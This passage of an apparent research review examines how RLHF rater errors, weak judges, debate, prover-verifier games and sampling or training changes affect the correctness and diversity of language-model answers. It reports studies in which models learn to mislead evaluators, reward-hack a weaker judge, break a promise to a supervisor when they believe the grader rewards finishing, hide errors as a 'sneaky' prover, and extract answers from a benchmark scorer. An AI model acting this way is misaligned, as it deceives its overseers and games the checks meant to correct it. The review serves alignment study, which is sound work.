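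A correct test can also take too long to run on many attempts. The August agents could train a model in about 30 minutes, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some serious failures will appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. If a team can run only five attempts, the narrow model B in the example does better.

Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. This would make benchmark design more important, which again requires taste, because someone must decide which failures deserve a benchmark and whether a higher score means a safer model. Agents can help by testing whether a benchmark is easy to cheat, as they did in April when they found ways to extract the correct answers from the scoring system. But they can't learn from a score that they have overlooked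 a type of failure nobody has described.

Often the only way to filter conceptual arguments is to have someone read them. Reward models are a weak substitute because they separate bad answers from good ones better than they separate good from excellent. When filtering is this unreliable, an individual researcher may be better off with the narrow assistant, whose average idea is better. But the field as a whole suffers if most researchers consult assistants that tend to combine existing approaches, because fewer people will question an assumption that those approaches share, and later tests can't recover the arguments they would have made.

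Mistakes are also harder to catch in this kind of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose measurable failures partly for that reason, citing the argument that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors go unnoticed.

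## What happens when non-experts supervise the model?

Preference fine-tuning turns raters' judgments into a model's behaviour, so their mistakes can end up in the model too. The worry about non-expert raters rests on three premises:

- Raters reward the answer that looks best to them.
- Training finds the answers that earn the highest reward.
- Where most raters are mistaken, the better answer earns a lower reward.

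If all three are true, a model that knows more than its raters learns to give the answer they expect.

Suppose a user asks how to treat ordinary low back pain. Medical guidelines recommend staying active and advise against a scan unless there are warning signs such as numbness or loss of bladder control. This sounds careless to many laypeople, who would consider bed rest and a scan more thorough. If 70% of raters prefer the answer with bed rest and a scan, tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the correct answer by (70/30)^10, or about 4,800. A model that gave the correct advice 99% of the time before tuning would then give it about 2% of the time. The correct advice would remain more common only if fewer than about 61% of raters preferred the wrong answer.

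This calculation assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that the raters share a mistake rather than simply not knowing the answer. If 25 raters each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the better answer, their majority is right 85% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further. Lay raters are therefore most harmful where a wrong answer is widely believed or, as in the reader studies, where most people like a quality that experts don't. Raters who have time to look up the guidelines may not make the mistake.

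### Can approval rise without correctness?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared people's approval of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the dataset.

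The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human ratings (0.59) almost as strongly as human ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

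The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
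|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, although they spent as long on each question as before. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself.

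*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all, so they could not assess whether an answer was right.

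Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, in which the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

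*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team defends hiding the passages from the reward model and argues that people with limited time can't check long documents either. They also point out that common training software shortens texts.

The reply is reasonable about the judge but doesn't address the main difficulty with the model. The argument from rater error concerns a model that knows more than its raters, but in most of these reading examples the model couldn't have known the answer. The experiment shows that approval can rise without correctness when neither the model nor the judge can establish the truth, but it doesn't show a capable model abandoning a right answer. The programming result is stronger evidence because most problem descriptions were complete and passing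 two simple tests is a realistic substitute for a hurried check.

### Do models learn what the grader wants?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A smaller, less capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the test problems when it tried them itself.

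Supervision by a weaker judge helped at first, and the model being trained reached 72.6% accuracy, outperforming its judge. But as training continued, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers could see when accuracy peaked because the math problems had known answers, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

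A model might reach such answers by trial and error, or it might learn to work out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect the second kind of learning. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wanted one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy does what it was trained to believe the grader wants, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

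They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Most of the preferences were about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others.

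The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This supports the premise that training finds what earns reward, and suggests that a model can do so by forming beliefs about its grader. It could then apply raters' misconceptions to questions they never judged. For example, after learning that raters like bed rest for back pain, it might also recommend rest for a sore knee. But the graders in these documents were mostly automatic code checkers, not laypeople, and the tested versions of o3 were not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the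 kinds of task they tested.

### Can a model learn more than its supervisors know?

The argument also assumes that a model trained on mistaken judgments will learn the mistakes, which isn't always true. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model outperforms the weaker supervisor that trained it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a GPT-4-level model only on the judgments of a GPT-2-level model, and it closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One explanation is that the true pattern is easier for the strong model to learn than the supervisor's scattered errors.

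More supervision can undo this advantage. The same paper cites large studies of language models in which adding examples labelled by the weak model eventually stopped the strong model from surpassing it. Presumably the strong model had by then learned the weak model's errors too.

Newer methods try to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the strong model on those. The strong model can then teach a still stronger one.

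One method that Wen and colleagues' research agents found in April 2026 relies on the strong model instead. It keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model represents them, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. This method closed 75% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers.

Such a filter can catch an isolated mistake but may miss a shared misconception. If raters prefer bed rest in every question about back pain, similar examples will all have the same wrong label and appear to confirm each other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student learns from them, not by accuracy alone. A supervisor who makes many random mistakes could be better than one who makes a few consistent ones.

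A strong model also needs clear preferences of its own to correct its supervisor. In the April team's unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that a better way of asking the model would have produced a clearer signal.

### Can a critic help a weak judge?

Another approach is to help raters make better judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In the back pain example, an opponent could point out that guidelines advise against bed rest and that scans often reveal harmless abnormalities. Raters might then prefer the correct answer.

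*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

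Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison meant to resemble the feedback in RLHF, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. A weighted vote combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are useful but modest, since guessing would give 50% and the debate group started below that. Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

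The evidence from training is more encouraging. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment. The model that wrote the solutions also acted as the critic, writing short arguments that a solution was wrong. The critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
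| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy as training went on. That stability matters more than the extra two percentage points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from debate on questions with checkable answers.

However, the critic has its own incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic's arguments grew longer until it won nearly every case. The researchers solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, though they warn that such a limit may cut off useful explanations. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

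### Answers that non-experts can check

Developers can also train the model to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

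As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore makes honest solutions easier to check, but it also produces a model that is good at hiding errors, and developers would have to keep that model out of use.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a drop the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They suggest dividing the work between a solver, which learns only to find the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. In their experiment with small models,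 the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, while their version of the original method reached 22.3%.

This avoids the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily. Both studies also used known answers during training, so for the question about back pain, someone would first have to supply the correct advice.

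Ordinary preference fine-tuning may not encourage checkable answers by itself. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how well weaker models can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Scores from openly available reward models did not track how useful the reasoning was to the weaker models.

### Is a predictable model safer?

Some people might welcome the narrowing. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, a tester can learn from a few samples what most users will see. A hospital may prefer an assistant that gives every patient the same sound advice to one whose advice is occasionally brilliant and occasionally dangerous. Tuning can also make harmful answers much rarer, which is an improvement even if it removes some good answers too.

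When tuning makes a failure rarer, it also makes the failure harder to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 20 before tuning and one out of 100,000 afterwards. A tester who draws 100 answers has a 99% chance of seeing the problem before tuning and a 0.1% chance afterwards. Over ten million answers, the tuned model would still give dangerous advice about 100 times, compared with 500,000 before. The tuned model is far safer, but 100 clean answers are weak evidence of that, because a model that fails 3% of the time would also pass the test about one time in 20.

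Uniform answers also weaken a common way of spotting mistakes, which is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers meant essentially the same thing, and comparing them was no better than chance at identifying errors. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens was still a weak signal of error, so testers who can see token probabilities have an advantage over those who see only the text.

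A model that is predictable on one set of prompts isn't necessarily predictable on others either. An auditor who tested the late version of o3 only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found a fairly consistent and honest model, and missed how often it broke its promise when it believed the opposite.

AI judges can examine many more answers than people can, but they add less protection if they make the same mistakes as the model or as each other. If two judges each miss 10% of errors, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. More accurate models tend to share more mistakes, as the multiple-choice comparisons showed.

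Carro and colleagues found a related problem when judges discussed a case before deciding. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, while in panels of different models they more often gave up incorrect answers. Predictable outputs make routine checks easier, but checking them well also requires testers who vary the circumstances and judges who don't all share the model's blind spots.

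### Typical answers, flattery and deception

A model that gives wrong advice about back pain may have learned the popular answer, may be agreeing with the user, or may be deliberately withholding a correct answer it has learned. Training on raters' approval may cause any of the three, but each requires a different test.

| Explanation | What the model would do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward typical answers | Recommend bed rest to everyone, because that was already a common answer | Compare how often it gives each answer before and after tuning, using prompts that don't reveal the user's opinion |
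| Flattery | Recommend bed rest to users who believe in it and activity to those who don't | Change only the opinion that the user expresses |
| Deliberate deception | Recommend bed rest although it has concluded that activity is better | Show that it has the right answer available and withholds it for a purpose |

The answer raters expect is not always the typical one. If the base model mostly recommended activity, a shift to bed rest would bring the model closer to what raters expect but further from its typical answer. Rater error can therefore weaken the pull toward typical answers as well as strengthen it.

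Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. This doesn't show deliberate deception, because the model may not have known that those answers were wrong. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on the models in this study. The detector may have been inadequate, or the models may have had no hidden intention to detect.

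Højmark and colleagues come closer to evidence of deception, because changing only the model's beliefs changed whether it kept its promise. In some cases, the model acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking the promise. But the test can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, such as avoiding further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking and scheming as separate risks because a model that seeks a high reward on its current task may behave differently from one with a longer-term plan.

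If raters rewarded recommendations of bed rest for back pain often enough, the model could learn to recommend it without forming any belief about the raters or intending to mislead anyone. A test for deception would then find nothing, even though the advice was wrong.

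## Can variety be restored without losing quality?

Users who find a model repetitive can change its sampling settings or reword their request, and developers can change the training. Most of these remedies make answers more varied, which is easy to measure. Judging whether the extra answers are good is harder, and most of the studies relied only on another model to do it.

### Why does a higher temperature recover so little?

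Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more likely, whether good or useless, and far more of them are useless.

Suppose a model gives one good token a probability of 90% and nine other good tokens 1% each, while 10,000 bad tokens share the last 1%.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other good tokens | Bad tokens |
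|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At a temperature of 1.25, the good alternatives are nearly twice as common as before, but the bad tokens are 12 times as common. An answer has hundreds of tokens, so that error rate would spoil nearly every answer. This may be why janus's answers became incoherent at high temperatures.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 14 models. When they asked for random strings of two, three or four digits, the trade-off between variety and validity was steeper for longer strings.

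Other settings discard the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability, and min-p drops any token that is too unlikely compared with the most likely one. All three work well only if good tokens rank above bad ones. To check whether they do, the researchers tried many possible next tokens in answers to open-ended requests, had the model finish each text, and used a judge model to rate the results. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so every cut-off excluded good tokens or kept bad ones.

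The researchers then used the judge's ratings to block bad tokens, whatever their rank, in the first two steps of each answer. With at least 80% of answers valid, average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best cut-off rule and 0.25 with no filtering. The results varied widely, but they suggest that models contain good alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. Users can't apply this filter themselves, because it requires finishing and judging a text for every candidate token.

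### Does asking for several answers help?

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. It changes only the prompt. The user asks the model to "generate a set of five possible responses" with a probability for each, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

The idea is that a tuned model tends to give one particular reply to each kind of request. Asked for one joke about coffee, it gives the most typical joke. Asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives a distribution of jokes, which the researchers argue resembles the one it learned in pretraining. When they asked models to name a US state, the usual prompt mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for all 50 states, averaged over ten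 trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus.

For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced outputs whose embedding distance from one another was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of outputs from the usual prompt. Some of the added variety was clearly in the ideas. Given the opening "Without a goodbye," the usual prompt repeatedly produced a story about a woman named Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories involving an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses during a set.

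People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With the usual prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling it stayed near 30%, so after DPO the model kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for the usual prompt. DPO had apparently made much of the remaining variety harder to reach but had not erased it. However, a model that writes five poems in one reply can use the earlier ones to avoid repeating itself, so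 its poems may differ from those the base model would have written.

Human raters judged only diversity, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality. On poems, the basic version of verbalized sampling received quality scores comparable to those of other prompts. Smaller models lost more quality than larger ones.

A training experiment gives more independent evidence that the variety is useful. The researchers had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompt, then trained three small models on the questions. Average accuracy on standard tests was 32.8% without this training. It rose to 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling and 34.3% with questions from plain lists, but fell to 30.6% with the repetitive questions from the usual prompt.

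*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) cast doubt on the role of the probabilities. The researchers asked models to list every answer they could think of, with and without probabilities. They then added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. The table shows the results for 50 answers to each open-ended request.

| Model | Full list | Full list with probabilities | Wording based on the original method |
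|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10.00% | 9.24% | 9.05% |
| GPT-4o | 11.01% | 8.65% | 7.30% |

On questions with a fixed set of answers, the results for Llama were mixed, and GPT-4o again did better with the plain list. This wasn't an exact replication, because the original method asked for a few answers at a time and measured embedding distance. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for many answers together. The human ratings of jokes fit this, although the ratings of poems and stories suggest that the probabilities can also help.

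Long lists can also lower quality. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each request and asked for one answer at a time, 50 answers contained about 14 distinct ones, with an average quality score of 4.9 out of 10 from a reward model. Full lists contained about 28 distinct answers, but the average score fell to 3.7, and answers later in a list tended to score lower.

Combining variety and quality in one number can hide a loss of quality. OLMo 2 with one billion parameters got a combined score of 23.8%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20.8%. The small model gave about 43 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0, while Claude gave 24 with an average of 5.0. The small model might suit someone who wants a long list of cat names, but probably not someone who wants one excellent name.

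### Can developers train on unusual answers?

Developers can keep DPO but change the pairs of answers used in training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called DivPO, in which the preferred answers are rare and high-quality and the rejected answers are common and low-quality.

Suppose a reward model scores four metaphors about time. Two about rivers score 9 and 4, one about a pickpocket scores 7, and one that makes no sense scores 1. Pairing the best answer with the worst would teach the language model to prefer the river metaphor that scored 9. With a quality threshold of 6, DivPO would instead teach it to prefer the pickpocket metaphor over the river metaphor that scored 4. The threshold prevents the model from learning to prefer nonsense, but the method passes over the highest-scoring answer.

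Chung and colleagues (2025) also favour unusual answers, but by giving more weight in training to good answers that differ from others to the same prompt. A fresh metaphor then influences the model more than another good metaphor about a river.

*Forty Shades of Blue* compared its own method with DivPO. With written reasoning turned off, DivPO raised the embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers to open-ended requests from 0.132 to 0.274, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. With reasoning on, the distance rose only from 0.136 to 0.200, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. Those tests measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so they can't show whether the unusual answers were good.

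### Can a different objective keep more answers?

The simplest change to the objective is to weaken or remove the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to do this with verifiable rewards and reports that they can raise pass@k but often make training unstable or lower first-attempt accuracy.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) take a more selective approach, based on the fact that the KL divergence has two parts:

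KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −entropy(π) − average log π_ref(answer)

Entropy is the average of −log π(answer), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The other part keeps the model close to answers that the reference model finds likely. The usual penalty gives both parts the weight β. Slocum and colleagues weight them separately. With τ as the weight on entropy, the optimum becomes

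π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) × exp(r(y)/τ)

If τ is twice β, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities is the square root of what ordinary training would give. In the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred A, the model would give A about 8 times as often as B instead of 58 times. Two equally good answers that started at 30% and 2% would end with a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 15 to 1. This is the same as applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers, whereas users' temperature settings apply to single tokens.

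Preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues propose, goes further and drops the reference model. It maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), so the optimum is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r)

One method trains a model to give answers in proportion to raters' preferences. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of raters prefer A, the model gives A exactly 60% of the time. But when researchers tried this on the small model OPT-1.3B, it stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The researchers suspect this happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and even a small probability for each adds up.

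They therefore applied preference matching only to text that was reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for everything else. This brought the model's relative preferences between pairs of answers 29% closer to the reward model's for Llama-2-7B and 41% closer for OPT-1.3B. It isn't clear that the answers became more varied. In a typical comparison for Llama, reported entropy was 0.79 with the new method and 1.05 with ordinary RLHF, and the new method's answers were more than twice as long. Its perplexity was also slightly higher. Neither people nor a judge model assessed quality.

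Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, keeps the usual objective but changes the rewards so that all good answers end up equally likely. It takes a good answer A that the reference model already favours and raises the reward of every rarer good answer B to

r(A) + β × log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]

For the answers that started at 30% and 2%, the ratio is 15 and its natural logarithm is about 2.7. At β = 0.1, MARA gives the rarer answer 0.27 extra reward. Training on that reward raises the rarer answer's probability relative to the common one's by a factor of exp(0.27/0.1), or about 15, which cancels the common answer's lead. Answers that aren't good enough keep their original rewards.

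GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules. However, MARA's optimum gives each good text the same probability, so an idea with 100 good wordings gets 100 times as much probability as an idea with one. It also makes a merely good answer as likely as an excellent one.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, corrects the feedback loop that favours common answers. It divides each answer's reward by the answer's share of the current batch, with a minimum share to stop very rare answers from getting enormous rewards. Suppose a batch of 16 contains one correct answer eight times and another twice. Each copy of the common answer gets a reward of 1/0.5, or 2, and each copy of the rare one gets 1/0.125, or 8, so both answers get 16 in total.

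At the method's optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This preserves variety but does little to favour the best answer. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and ten passable ones have rewards of 0.5 each, the model gives the excellent answer 17% of the time. Under the ordinary objective with β = 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities would give it 94% of the time.

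On tasks with a known set of valid answers, coverage of those answers rose from 32% to 90% when the model reconstructed three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% when it proposed logical rules in a genetics task. An automatic check confirmed that the answers were valid, and they were distinct solutions rather than rewordings. But the method was sensitive to its settings. The 44% coverage of causal diagrams mentioned earlier was its best result on that task, and other batch sizes and minimum shares gave as little as 18%.

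The method also has to count how often each answer occurs. That is easy for diagrams, but with stories a developer would first have to decide which ones to treat as the same.

### Can a model choose what to vary?

A model can also choose an idea before it starts writing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split the probability of an answer into two parts:

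P(answer | prompt) = Σ R(tags | prompt) × Q(answer | prompt, tags)

The tags are short labels such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and the sum runs over all possible sets of tags. R determines what the answer is about, and Q determines how the model writes it. The researchers want to keep R unchanged from pretraining while SFT improves Q.

One method puts descriptive tags before each passage of the pretraining text, so the model learns which subjects tend to follow from a given context. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples also include tags, but the training loss ignores them. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning to prefer the subjects in the SFT data. When someone uses the model, it writes its own tags first and then the answer.

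The researchers tested this on stories, using a judge model to label features such as the main character, location and genre, so they measured variety in content more than in wording. For their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy of these labels was 8.56 before SFT, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%.

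A judge model rated stories from the new method as much more varied and similar in quality, but the quality was not high in absolute terms. One published example describes a world with soaring crime and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The method also requires adding tags to the pretraining data. When the researchers added them only during SFT, diversity stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT. They didn't test whether the variety survives preference fine-tuning.

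*Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, presents a method that works on a finished model. During training, the system prompt gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and six roles answer the same request. Leaving out weights, each answer's reward is

quality + gate × distance to the most similar other answer + penalties

The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so nonsense gets no reward for being different. The threshold depends on the scores of five answers from the original model. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. Using the nearest answer prevents five similar answers from sharing credit for one that stands out.

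Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. With reasoning turned off, embedding distance on open-ended requests rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The paper's quality figure is accuracy on the seven general tests, so it doesn't measure the quality of those varied answers. NoveltyBench, which tests whether models can give distinct and useful answers, does automatically score the quality of the answers.

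| Model | Embedding distance, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.224, 0.470 | 4.58, 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.258, 0.800 | 4.90, 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312, 0.392 | 4.80, 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.408, 0.521 | 4.14, 2.70 |

Quality rose in two cases and fell in two, including the case where variety increased most. When the researchers removed the quality part of the reward, variety was highest but accuracy collapsed.

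One example shows both the benefit and the drawback. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. But the similar titles suggest a new repetitive pattern, and some of the books fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

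### When is variety unwanted?

Someone who asks for Albert Einstein's birthday wants the same answer every time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want to use preference matching only for questions of opinion or taste. A request such as "name a US state" has many correct answers, so a model can vary its answers without making mistakes. On 40 such questions, verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all of its output was still correct.

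In mathematics, a problem may have one answer but several ways to reach it. Springer and colleagues have suggested but not tested using tags to describe a proof's strategy, so that the model would vary its method but not its conclusion.

The numbered roles let the user or developer switch variety on and off, but they still have to decide when to use them. Without a role, the model gives a single answer as usual. In that mode, training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the general tests from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off and from 75.8% to 76.8% with reasoning on. However, with reasoning on, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

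Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a request and predict which of 18 models would give the best set of answers. Using its predictions raised the combined score for variety and quality from 23.8%, with the best single model, to 26.3%. Perfect choices would have reached 33.0%. A request therefore contains some information about which model will give it a varied set of good answers, but they didn't test whether a classifier can recognise when the user wants only one answer. Disagreement between raters could be another clue to whether variety is appropriate, since the reward models that predict a range of scores can partly detect it. But raters also disagree about how long a factual answer should be, which doesn't justify varying the facts.

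### Do the excellent answers come back?

Several of these methods set a quality threshold and encourage variety among the answers that pass. This can make a rare excellent answer more common even if the reward model doesn't score it above the merely good ones. If one excellent answer has a probability of 1% and nine good ones share the rest, making all ten equally likely raises the excellent one to 10%. But with 999 good alternatives instead of nine, it falls to 0.1%.

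Whether such a threshold helps also depends on how well the reward model ranks good answers. In the earlier example, a reward model that reversed the order of the better half of answers led training to the median answer. The table shows how often the answer a user gets would beat a random answer from the reference model, both under ordinary training at β = 0.01 and under a method that accepts the better half of answers and keeps their relative frequencies unchanged.

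| Training and selection | Reward model ranks correctly | Reward model reverses the better half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one answer | 99% | 51% |
| Ordinary, expert picks the best of 16 | over 99% | 53% |
| Threshold, one answer | 75% | 75% |
| Threshold, expert picks the best of 16 | 97% | 97% |

If the reward model is accurate, the threshold discards useful information, and ordinary training gives better answers. The threshold limits the damage when the reward model can't rank the better half of the answers, but an expert still has to find the excellent ones.

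The best evidence that variety can produce better answers comes from molecule design, where a program scores each result. Sinha and colleagues compared inverse probability scaling with a standard method, allowing each 10,000 scored molecules. Inverse probability scaling produced 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, while the standard method produced 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418, so the relative advantage was larger for the better molecules.

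There is no comparable result for writing. In the tests of verbalized sampling, people rated how different the texts were, while models scored the quality of the stories and poems. Trained readers did clearly prefer some AI prose to human work, but that prose came from supervised fine-tuning on a single author's books, which gave the model a particular standard to imitate instead of a general reward for being different.

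## Does giving experts more weight produce better answers?

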